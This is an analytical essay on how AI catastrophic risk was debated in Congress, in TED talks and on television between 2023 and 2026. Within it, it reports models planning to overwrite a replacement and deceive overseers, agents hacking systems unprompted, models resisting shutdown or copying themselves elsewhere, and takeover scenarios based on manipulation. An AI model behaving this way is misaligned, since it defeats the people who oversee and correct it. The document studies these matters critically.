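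Members could speak more freely at less formal meetings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Min's office's website, describes a House roundtable on 16 April where members took turns sharing their worries. These ranged from civil servants pasting sensitive data into chatbots to military AI refusing on moral grounds to kill.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held his own event on 29 April and streamed it live from the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that it lasted about 75 minutes. Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, sat on the panel, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined from China. Tegmark recommended a trip to the Washington zoo to see whether the smartest species was in the cages. All four speakers agreed that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of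 a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction was not overstated.

Sanders chose the panel, so nobody on it doubted the premise. His complaint that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat was also unfair, given the July 2023 hearing. But he got Chinese experts to speak to an American audience, which mattered because politicians often cite China as the reason not to slow down. Xue called the idea of a race between the two countries inaccurate. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter that published a transcript, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

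The session that drew the most attention was a private briefing, held without cameras, that Sanders convened for senators of both parties on 16 September, days after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread online. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that it lasted an hour and that the speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher. According to Common Dreams, Cotra had helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. Russell had wanted a kill switch that would activate if an AI system broke into other computers, so senators now had a real case to discuss.

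Senators can admit ignorance in a closed briefing because they aren't performing for cameras, but the public has no testimony to check. Viewers learned about this briefing from advocates. Sanders gave NPR an interview the day before it, and Tegmark told Fox afterwards that concern was finally breaking through in Washington. In Cirrone (2026), *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, Tegmark asks for an "FDA for AI", a safety review like the one for new medicines. Marcus had asked the Senate for the same thing 40 months earlier.

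### What became of the proposals

| Proposal | Who made it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences from a new agency | Altman and Marcus, May 2023 | No federal law |
| No legal immunity for AI under Section 230 | Blumenthal and Hawley, June 2023 | Cruz blocked a quick vote that December |
| Compulsory testing before release | Altman, Marcus and Amodei, 2023 | No federal law |
| Compulsory kill switch | Russell, July 2023 | No federal law |
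| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Greg Casar, September 2026 | Introduced but not passed |

The bill that followed most directly from the hearings would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal said in July 2023 that he and Hawley had based the bill on witnesses' advice. It would have helped people defamed or defrauded with AI, but would have done little about the risk of losing control of AI.

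Part of Altman's plan took effect for a while without Congress. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the kind of threshold Altman had called easiest. The order didn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. In September, California enacted a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

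In September 2026 a federal law on catastrophic risk briefly looked possible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on a bill that senators might introduce within a week. Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

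Sanders and Casar had meanwhile introduced their ban, which would also pause other advanced AI until new safeguards were in place. In 2023 Booker had dismissed even a six-month pause, saying, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." On 2 December 2026 Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and complained that Congress still hadn't required the most basic safeguards, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports.

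## TED talks on AI catastrophe after ChatGPT

When Nick Bostrom and Sam Harris warned TED audiences about superintelligence, they had to describe machines that nobody had built. By April 2023, most of the audience had probably tried ChatGPT, so speakers could start from its mistakes. By 2025, they could cite experiments in which similar models schemed to avoid being replaced. The speakers disagreed about what would go wrong, and their proposed remedies ranged from limits on chatbots for children to a worldwide ban backed by military force.

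### Yudkowsky's six minutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the bleakest of these talks, at TED2023 in Vancouver. He had six minutes and no slides, and said he had learned only the Friday before that he needed to be there. He had worked since 2001 on how to shape a powerful artificial mind so that it doesn't kill everyone, and he thought he had failed.

*Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (Yudkowsky, 2023) opens with the claim that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, because engineers just nudge enormous grids of numbers towards better performance until the system works. Yudkowsky said that if companies keep enlarging these systems, they will at some point produce one smarter than humanity. He couldn't say when, but guessed that it would take between zero and two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind ChatGPT.

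He said that no hopeful account of what happens next had stood up to sceptical examination, and that nobody had an engineering plan detailed enough for him to criticise. He also said that rewarding a system when people approve of its answers would not produce a mind that still wants good things once smarter than its graders. Much of his argument depends on this claim, but he had no time to defend it and told viewers to look up one of his essays.

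Yudkowsky added that viewers didn't have to accept his exact predictions, only to expect trouble on "the first really serious, really critical try". If engineers have a 30 per cent chance of getting a hard design right on each attempt, their chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97 per cent. If the first failure kills everyone, the chance stays at 30 per cent. So Yudkowsky could call alignment solvable in principle and still expect everyone to die.

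Developers can practise on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky said that a system smart enough to be truly dangerous would differ from them in important ways. More hopeful researchers think more of the lessons will carry over, and Yudkowsky gave no evidence on that point.

He also declined to predict how a machine would win. People can be sure that Stockfish, a top chess program, will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. That is a good reply to people who think a danger must be vague because nobody can describe it in detail. But Stockfish starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent. Without its queen and both rooks it would lose to a good club player, and a newly built AI would start with far fewer resources than humanity has. The comparison also assumes that the AI would be our opponent.

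The host pressed Yudkowsky for one or two ways an AI catastrophe could happen. Yudkowsky imagined sending the design of an air conditioner to the 11th century. People could build it and still be surprised by the cold air, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. He then suggested extreme persuasion, a synthetic virus that gives people a cold and makes them easier to persuade, and artificial organisms held together by stronger bonds than proteins are.

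The host also asked why a machine without envy or anger would want to harm anyone. Yudkowsky replied that a system whose goal had no limit, even if the goal was only to make tiny molecular squiggles, would keep seeking more material. He said it could kill people as a side effect, or to stop them from building a rival.

Yudkowsky said he had no realistic plan. His best suggestion was an international coalition that would ban large training runs, track all sales of the specialised chips and monitor every data centre. Its members would have to risk a shooting war to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that hadn't signed. The host mentioned fears that such views could justify anything. Yudkowsky answered that only states and treaties could achieve this, and that the "killer argument" against violence by individuals was that it wouldn't work.

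Yudkowsky added that all international agreements ultimately rest on force. One viewer correctly objected that most trade and climate agreements rest on mutual benefit. Those agreements can survive some cheating, but a single successful violation might defeat a ban on superintelligence, so his proposal would need much stricter enforcement than most treaties get.

### An early copy, and complaints about his manner

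TED released Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk on 11 July 2023, but an independently run TEDx group in India had already posted a copy on its YouTube channel in early May. The channel soon took it down, but by then *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a post by a user called bayesed, had shared it on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Some people there mistook it for a talk at a minor TEDx event and were embarrassed for him.

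The harshest comments on Yudkowsky's talk came from admirers. One, who credited him with bringing them into the field, called him a bad public speaker who made people look for reasons to disagree, and said he should improve quickly or step aside. Another pointed to the standing ovation and argued that his lack of polish helped, because he looked like a scientist warning of a disaster rather than someone seeking status. A third thought nanotechnology sounded too much like science fiction and would have preferred examples such as hacked nuclear facilities or an engineered virus.

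The commenters disagreed even about why the audience laughed. Some thought the laughter was nervous, and others thought people were laughing at his jokes. Nearly all the commenters already knew the argument, so their comments are poor evidence of how newcomers reacted to it.

### Marcus, Choi and machines that get things wrong

Gary Marcus spoke at the same conference and worried about AI that isn't clever enough. In *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (Marcus, 2023), he asked whether truth could survive systems that produce falsehoods so fluently. One of his examples was a chatbot's report that Elon Musk had died in a 2018 car crash. The model had learned from plenty of text about Musk, Teslas and fatal crashes, and it combined them into a likely sentence without checking whether it was true. Propagandists could produce such stories in bulk, and Marcus thought democracy might not cope.

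Marcus's technical remedy was to combine neural networks, which learn well from huge amounts of data, with older symbolic AI, which stores facts and rules explicitly and can reason from them. He also proposed a global, non-profit organisation to regulate AI. Yudkowsky wanted international control too, but Marcus's agency would have plenty to regulate even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

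The computer scientist Yejin Choi also gave a talk at TED2023, titled *Why AI is incredibly smart and shockingly stupid*. She told GPT-4 that five items of clothing had taken five hours to dry in the sun, and asked how long 30 would take. Its answer was 30 hours. She also asked how to measure six litres with a 12-litre jug and a six-litre jug, and got a long, absurd procedure. She said that hoping larger models would acquire common sense was like trying to reach the moon by making the world's tallest building taller one inch at a time.

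Leading models now handle such puzzles easily. The earlier failures were never good evidence against Yudkowsky either, because his argument is about machines that have stopped making silly mistakes.

Choi's better point was that adding "do not kill humans" to the instructions of Bostrom's paperclip machine wouldn't be enough, because the machine might kill all the trees instead. Stuart Russell had made much the same argument with his example of an acidified ocean. Russell wanted a machine that is unsure what people value and asks them, whereas Choi wanted researchers to teach machines common sense and human norms directly. She also wanted smaller models, and training data that the public could inspect.

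### Luccioni on present harms

In October 2023 Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, gave a talk called *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*. She had received an email from a stranger who said her work would end humanity. She told the audience that concern about such a future distracts people from damage AI is already doing.

Luccioni had found that training Bloom, a language model she helped create, used as much energy as 30 homes use in a year and emitted 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. She also showed a tool that lets artists search image generators' training data for their own work, and another that displays the faces these generators produce for different professions. Like *Coded Bias*, her talk presented harms that viewers could see and people they could hold responsible for them.

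She was arguing about priorities, and her evidence doesn't show that the larger danger is unreal. Twenty-five tonnes of carbon dioxide has no bearing on whether a future system would resist correction. Her argument is strongest where attention or money is scarce and the two concerns need different things. Some measures would serve both, such as a law requiring companies to disclose how they trained a model, which would help artists and safety researchers.

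### Boeree on competition

Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, blamed competition for the danger from AI in her 2023 talk, *The dark side of competition in AI*. She began with social media filters that beautify faces. Each influencer gains by using one, but once they all do, nobody has an advantage and everybody feels worse about their own face. She called this trap Moloch, after a god in an old story to whom people sacrificed their children in return for power.

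In an example with invented numbers, two AI companies compete for a prize worth 100 points, and each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips safety work, its chance rises to 80 per cent. Each company that skips the work also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which both would lose 300 points.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 5 |
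| Company cuts corners | 65 | 20 |

The table gives the company's expected points. A company expects more points from cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and get 20 points each instead of 50. Neither has to be reckless or greedy for this to happen, and replacing their chief executives wouldn't help.

Boeree hoped that companies would compete on safety instead. That can happen if customers or governments reward it, but companies can easily abandon promises that nothing else backs. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on alignment, and it disbanded the team in May 2024.

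### Tegmark's mathematical proofs

Max Tegmark began his second TED talk, released in December 2023, by saying that things had gone even worse than he predicted in his first. AI had advanced faster than most people expected, and governments had done almost nothing to regulate it. Tegmark thought testing systems for bad behaviour would never be enough against a superintelligent opponent. In a talk to researchers that month, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), he set a stricter standard, that harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics".

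His method has four steps:

1. A person writes a specification, which is an exact statement of what a program must do.
2. A powerful AI writes the program, together with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification.
3. A short, simple program checks the proof.
4. People use the new program only if its proof passes.

Nobody has to trust or understand the AI that did the writing, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said the checker was only 300 lines of code.

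For abilities that are hard to program directly, Tegmark proposed training a neural network to do the task, then having a second AI work out what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In his demonstration, a network learned to add from examples, an AI tool turned its method into a short program, and the verification tool Dafny proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Testing can't prove this, because even a million tests on pairs of ten-digit numbers would cover only about one in 100 trillion of the possible pairs.

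Addition, however, is unusually easy to specify. Tegmark wanted to make it impossible for anyone to create a designer pandemic, and nobody knows how to write that as a property of a program. The specification would have to define harm, so the first step runs into the difficulty that Russell and Choi described.

A proof also covers only what its authors have modelled. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark’s AI verification* describes a hypothetical program with a valid proof that it will switch itself off within a day. The program exploits a bug in the operating system, rewrites itself and keeps running. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want proofs for infrastructure as well as for AI, which would close some of these gaps, but every computer and lock they add must also be modelled accurately.

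The method looks more useful for narrow jobs. In his later talk Tegmark reported that AI could produce verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean, a more demanding language. Failures are fairly harmless, because people don't run a program that has no proof. His team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal, where the goal is security, which doesn't require a definition of human welfare.

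### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio based his TED2025 talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), on the difference between capability (what a system can do) and agency (how far it plans and acts in pursuit of goals). He said that agency worried him most. He cited a study that found the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months.

Bengio also described an experiment in which a model read that a new version would replace it. In its written reasoning, the model planned to overwrite the new version with its own code, then tried to deceive the people in charge. Sam Harris had used an analogy with ants to suggest how a machine might treat us, while Bengio could show his audience a plan that a model had written, although researchers had set up the situation to see what it would do.

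In the rest of the talk, summarised in Video Highlight's *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio complains that a sandwich faces more regulation than AI. He also introduces his alternative, "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world.

Bengio described the system's core in a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Users give the system a statement and some context, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training rewards it most for being a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many explanations and favours those that are simple and fit the data.

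Suppose somebody wants to release a new microbe. The predictor gives 90 per cent of the weight to a theory that implies the microbe is harmless, and 10 per cent to a rival theory that implies a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The predictor should report a risk of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. A system that used only the most heavily weighted theory would report no risk.

Ordinary chatbots learn to write what a person might write or what raters will like, so they may repeat a popular falsehood. Bengio wants his predictor to distinguish what people say from what is true. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he argues that such a system might withhold some of its knowledge but wouldn't lie.

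The predictor would first serve as a guardrail. Before an ordinary AI agent acts, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action will cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that chance is too high. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, recommends this use alongside regulation. Companies are more likely to accept a guardrail than a ban because they could keep their agents.

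The limit would have to be very low. If it allowed any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, an agent could take 10,000 actions just under the limit, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. The predictor would also have to predict consequences at least as well as the agent it was checking, or the agent could find harmful plans that looked safe to the predictor.

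Bengio argues that the predictor is unlikely to develop goals by accident, because agents make up an exponentially small share of the predictors that training could produce. But training doesn't choose predictors at random, and it could favour agents, however rare, if having goals helped a system to score well. Someone could also build an agent on purpose by repeatedly asking the predictor which action would most probably achieve some aim. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build the system, which will be a better test of whether it develops goals than the argument about rarity.

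### Tristan Harris's narrow path

The day after Bengio's talk, Tristan Harris spoke about who should hold the power that AI brings. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) is a tidier version of the case he presented two years earlier in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He expects chaos if everyone gets powerful AI and dystopia if a few companies or governments keep it to themselves. The chaos would include floods of deepfakes, more hacking and biological weapons that are easier to make. The dystopia would follow, he argues, because nobody deserves to be trusted with so much more power than everyone else. He wanted a "narrow path" between the two, on which power comes with matching responsibility.

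The two dangers call for opposing policies. Strict liability for open-source developers, for example, would reduce misuse but might leave only large companies able to afford the risk. Harris then admitted that his whole argument assumes people can control AI, and listed recent cases of models lying, cheating at games and trying to extend their own running time.

His proposals did little to address that admission. He called for product liability, whistleblower protections, limits on manipulative AI companions for children and resistance to mass surveillance. Whistleblowers could help expose a dangerous system, but none of these measures would stop a company from building one.

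Harris spent more effort arguing that the race is not inevitable. He said that if everyone knew that everyone else also found the current path insane, they could coordinate to leave it, as countries had done over nuclear tests and the ozone layer. In Boeree's terms, however, each company needs to know that its rivals will stop, not just that they dislike the race. The ozone treaty worked partly because manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and Harris conceded that AI would be much harder.

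### Views, and the 2026 programme

| Speaker and year of talk | Count | Site | Date of count | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Harris, 2016 | 5,024,015 | TED.com | January 2020 | Over 3 years |
| Max Tegmark, 2018 | 1,409,007 | TED.com | January 2020 | Under 2 years |
| Gary Marcus, 2023 | 1,519,061 | TED.com | July 2024 | Over 1 year |
| Tristan Harris, 2025 | 382,557 | TED.com | 17 May 2025 | About 16 days |
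| Yoshua Bengio, 2025 | 238,445 | YouTube | 11 June 2025 | About 22 days |

The view count for Tristan Harris's *Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation* (2025) comes from a copy of TED's page, and the count for Bengio's *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025) comes from a copy of its YouTube page. Both were taken too early to compare with the older totals, and they come from different sites. Marcus and Tegmark can be compared more fairly. Marcus spoke when AI was in the news every day, but after about a year his audience was about as large as Tegmark's was in 2020. ChatGPT made AI a more popular subject, but it also meant that people could hear about it in many other places.

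Talks about human extinction had nearly disappeared by TED2026, held in April. TED's accounts of the conference's last four days describe many talks about AI but none about extinction. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had observed that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's parties.

In the talk closest to the subject of catastrophe, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix said that AI would replace people unless they merged with it, according to TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026). On the same day, Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, warned that 50 million American workers could lose their jobs, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt wanted proof that AI is safe before children use it. TED's *Au revoir* (2026) describes Vikash Mansinghka's proposal for AI with human values built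 in from the start, which is closer to Bengio's project.

Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, recalled watching an agent improvise a way to translate speech in nine seconds, which he hadn't programmed it to do. TED's *Health, wealth and AI* (2026) treats this mainly as a question about consciousness, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth thought machines would not have. In Jump Associates' *Lessons from TED 2026* (2026), Dev Patnaik, who has attended TED for 20 years, recalls Steinberger giggling as he described releasing his agent without safeguards. Patnaik found less awe than in other years and more unease, mostly about surveillance cameras, autonomous drones and people's shrinking control over their own lives.

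## AI pioneers warning on television, 2023 to 2026

By 2026, TED speakers rarely discussed extinction anymore, but television interviewers were still asking Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about it. Both had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and producers treated that as a reason to trust their views on its dangers. Yann LeCun, who shared a prize with them for the same work, thought they were wrong about those dangers.

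### The prize and the resignation

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by strengthening some internal connections and weakening others. When Hinton began in the 1970s, almost nobody thought neural networks would work, and his PhD adviser told him to drop them before they ruined his career. They did work, so by the time he warned about AI on television, he had already been right once against the prevailing view in his field.

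Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, which gave reporters an event to cover. In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an 18-minute interview on American public television, he complained that everybody wanted to say he had left because Google was behaving badly, which was "more or less the opposite of the truth". He thought anyone paid by a company should consider its interests when talking to the media, and he wanted to be free of that obligation. Giving up his job made him more convincing than Elon Musk, who had used his own warning to announce a product, though Hinton was 75 and could have retired anyway.

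Fortune (2023) compared the interviews that followed to Paul Revere's ride. In one of them, Hinton told Reuters that AI might be "more urgent" than climate change. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield in October 2024, and presenters could then introduce him as a Nobel laureate. Bengio had kept his university post while Hinton worked for Google and LeCun for Facebook, so he had no AI company to defend.

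### *60 Minutes*, October 2023

Hinton's best-known interview, with Scott Pelley of *60 Minutes*, aired on 8 October 2023. According to the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Pelley began by asking whether humanity knows what it is doing, and Hinton said no.

Much of the interview was about whether chatbots understand anything. Sceptics say that chatbots only predict the next word. Hinton accepted this, but argued that predicting it very well requires understanding the sentence. To show this, he had devised a riddle for GPT-4. In it, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, the yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone, with a warning that the colours might not match later if he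 painted the yellow rooms anyway.

That answer is hard to explain if the model was only repeating familiar phrases. But the argument for existential risk depends only on machines being capable, and a chess program beats grandmasters whether or not it understands chess. Hinton also told Pelley that AI systems have experiences in the same sense as people do and will in time be conscious. He had given better advice in May, when he told Amanpour and Company that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue".

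The broadcast did not include Hinton's best reason for expecting machines to overtake us. In both interviews he pointed out that a chatbot has about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knows far more. In May he had also explained that a company can run the same model on 10,000 computers, let each copy learn from different data, and then share the changes in connection strengths, so that every copy knows what the others learned. He estimated that the copies share trillions of bits a second, while people share hundreds, a gap of roughly ten billion to one. The ratio exaggerates the machines' advantage, since one sentence can convey an idea that took years to find, but 10,000 people still can't each read a different book and then all know what is in every one.

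Pelley asked what follows when AI systems write and run their own computer code. Hinton called this a serious worry, because a system might escape control by modifying itself. Developers would then be running a program they hadn't tested, a difficulty Hinton didn't spell out.

Pelley next raised the usual objection that people could turn off a machine that became malevolent. Hinton answered that the machine would be able to manipulate people because it would have learned how from Machiavelli and every novel ever written. He later gave LBC, a British radio station, the analogy of an adult persuading a group of three-year-olds to hand over power by promising them free candy for a week.

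This explains how a machine could stop people from switching it off, but not why it would try. Near the end, Pelley asked why machines would want to take over. Hinton's 29-word reply gave no reason, so viewers had only Pelley's word "malevolent" as an explanation. Hinton said that he wasn't predicting a takeover, and that it wasn't clear anyone could prevent machines from ever wanting one.

The programme drew 9.68 million viewers, according to The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 10/8/23* (2023). That was a little above its usual audience, which Fortune (2023) put at close to nine million. American football probably helped, because CBS had just shown the end of a game to 23 million people. CBS repeated the interview on 16 June 2024. According to The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 6/16/24* (2024), 4.16 million people watched, more than saw that night's Tony Awards. The two audiences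 total 13.8 million, but some people will have seen both broadcasts. Both figures also cover the whole edition rather than the interview alone, and the June edition included a report on a women's prison and an interview with the musician Steven Van Zandt.

### What Hinton's number means

Hinton was reluctant to give a number at first. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told Brook Silva-Braga of CBS that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was between zero and 100 per cent, laughed, and settled on "not inconceivable". News reports quoted the phrase, and a forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, gave the context. Hinton had just said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them, and he then worried about a political system that needs everybody to be sensible. At that point he seemed at least as concerned about people misusing AI as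 about AI acting by itself.

In a recorded conversation in 2024, he said he really thought the existential threat was above 50 per cent, but didn't give that figure because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he considered 10 to 20 per cent plausible.

Hinton gave the lower range, 10 to 20 per cent, on *CBS Saturday Morning* in April 2025. Nolan's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him as saying that the chance of AI taking control is very likely more than 1 per cent and very likely less than 99. He called his 10 to 20 per cent estimate a "wild guess". He compared humanity to someone with a cute tiger cub who can't be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The network's online report, CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, included the tiger comparison and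 the range but left out the "wild guess". Hinton was estimating the chance of a takeover, which people might survive, though Axios and others have reported his figure as the chance of extinction.

When Ben Lazarus of the Spectator pressed him, Hinton said that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give each 50 per cent. But the answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the alternatives are that AI kills everyone, rules over the survivors or remains under human control, each gets a third.

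The podcast Keen On America took Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent as his way of saying he has no more idea than anyone else. The estimate is almost that imprecise, but it still carries some information as a compromise between his view and other people's. Suppose he thinks the risk is 50 per cent and a colleague thinks it is 1 per cent. The ordinary average is about 25 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds (1 to 1 and 1 to 99) gives about 9 per cent. A presenter who balances Hinton's public figure against a sceptic therefore counts the sceptics' views twice, because Hinton has already lowered the figure to account for them.

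### From trusting the companies to a mother's care

Hinton's advice changed more than his estimate of the risk. In May 2023 he called Google very responsible. He thought companies were better placed than governments to keep control of a superintelligence, because their researchers could experiment as they built it. He hadn't signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He considered a pause unrealistic, though he thought calling for one might be a sensible way to get media attention. He thought safety received about 1 per cent of the money and should get closer to half.

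In *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), a telephone interview with Nobel Prize Outreach just after he heard about his prize, Hinton said everybody knows the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, but he had no such simple recipe for keeping control of AI. He wanted governments to force the big companies to spend more on safety research.

By April 2025 he was asking the public to press governments to act, because AI companies were lobbying for less regulation even though there was hardly any. He was disappointed that Google had reversed its position on military AI. He wanted companies to devote about a third of their computing power to safety. CBS asked the companies how much they used for safety, and none gave a number.

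That August, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton gave the reason that had been missing from *60 Minutes*. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a smart AI will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He proposed building such machines to care about people as a mother cares for her baby, instead of trying to dominate them. In December he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months. He said a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

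The idea has one strength. By Nick Bostrom's reasoning about goals, a machine that cared about people would resist attempts to stop it caring, much as a mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child. But nobody, including Hinton, knows how to reliably give a machine that goal. A baby's control over its mother is also limited. Its crying brings food, but she decides where they live. Babies grow up to make their own decisions, but people in the care of a superintelligence might never do so, which would be close to an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

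### Bengio's alarm and his remedy

Bengio changed his mind at about the same time as Hinton. When ChatGPT appeared, he realised that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. In May 2023 he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He explained his reasoning at more length to the Senate and at TED, but in interviews he kept returning to machines that protect themselves. In October 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his warning that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

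Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio, who had once felt "desperate", had become more optimistic "by a big margin". He thought his non-profit, LawZero, had found a technical answer in Scientist AI, the predictor without goals that he had presented at TED. The historian Yuval Noah Harari joined LawZero's board.

Four days later, Bengio warned on the Indian channel Business Today TV that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction. Sharma (2026) reports in *Davos 2026* that Bengio also described models in laboratories resisting shutdown or trying to save themselves by hacking other computers.

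On a World Economic Forum podcast, Bengio explained why people might not be able to "just pull the plug". An AI good enough at hacking could copy itself onto many computers, leaving no single machine to switch off. Hinton had expected a machine to talk people out of switching it off. The two dangers need different defences, since better computer security would make copying harder but wouldn't protect an operator from persuasion.

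Bengio was less convincing about the motive. He said that almost every entity wants to preserve itself, which is true of animals but not of thermostats. His example of developers shutting down an old model to install a new one fits Bostrom's argument better.

On 24 November 2026, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* opened by describing Bengio as the most cited scientist alive and one of the three "godfathers" of AI. It presented him as worried that society isn't ready for what is coming. In January he had been optimistic that someone could build a safe system. The two views are compatible, because a safe design won't protect people if the leading companies build something else.

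### LeCun's dissent

LeCun, who had the same standing, reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that people who feared AI would take over the world were projecting human nature on to machines. He has often argued that people want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine won't share this desire merely because it is intelligent. He also compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

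LeCun is right about that, but Hinton's two subgoals don't depend on a desire to dominate. LeCun answers that engineers will build in limits the machine can't break. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether they would get those limits right. LeCun's turbojet comparison assumes engineers could learn from failures. The Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in flight twice in 1954 before investigators found the weakness in its fuselage. Hinton had told Pelley, much as Eliezer Yudkowsky had told TED, that people must get AI right on the first attempt.

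Bengio and Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether AI poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, which the organisers streamed online. The share of the audience that thought it did fell from 67 to 64 per cent, too small a change to show much. According to CBS News' *AI risks*, Andrew Ng was the sceptic when Hinton returned to CBS in September 2026.

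### What a prize for an invention shows

The Turing and Nobel committees honoured these researchers for methods that worked, and didn't assess their forecasts. Predicting whether AI will escape control means estimating how fast the methods will improve, what goals the systems will end up with, and how companies and governments will behave. Having invented neural networks helps with the first two, but hardly at all with the third.

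Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. Until shortly before March 2023 he expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, then cut his estimate to 20 years or less. He later admitted that he "didn't think we'd get here in only 40 years", as TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* reports. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2023 he told *60 Minutes* that AI was comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images, but hospitals still needed radiologists because their work involves much more than that. He was roughly right about the technology but wrong about its effect on the world, and a forecast of AI takeover has to get both right.

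Not all of these errors support the sceptics' case. Hinton and Bengio underestimated how fast general-purpose AI would advance, which is a reason to doubt reassuring timetables as well as alarming ones.

LeCun's disagreement further weakens the argument from authority. Suppose that each of the three has a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether the danger is serious, and that they judge independently. LeCun's disagreement then cancels out one of the other two's warnings, and the remaining warning should move someone who started at 50 per cent only to 60. The real effect should be smaller, because the three have worked together for decades and their judgements aren't independent.

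The prizes are better evidence against the claim that only people who don't understand AI worry about it. They also give more weight to what Hinton says about the networks themselves. He told Pelley that researchers designed the learning method but that nobody fully understands the networks it produces, and few people are better placed to know. He hoped the Nobel would make him more credible when he says chatbots understand language, but a physics prize can't settle that dispute, in which his opponents include linguists of Noam Chomsky's school.

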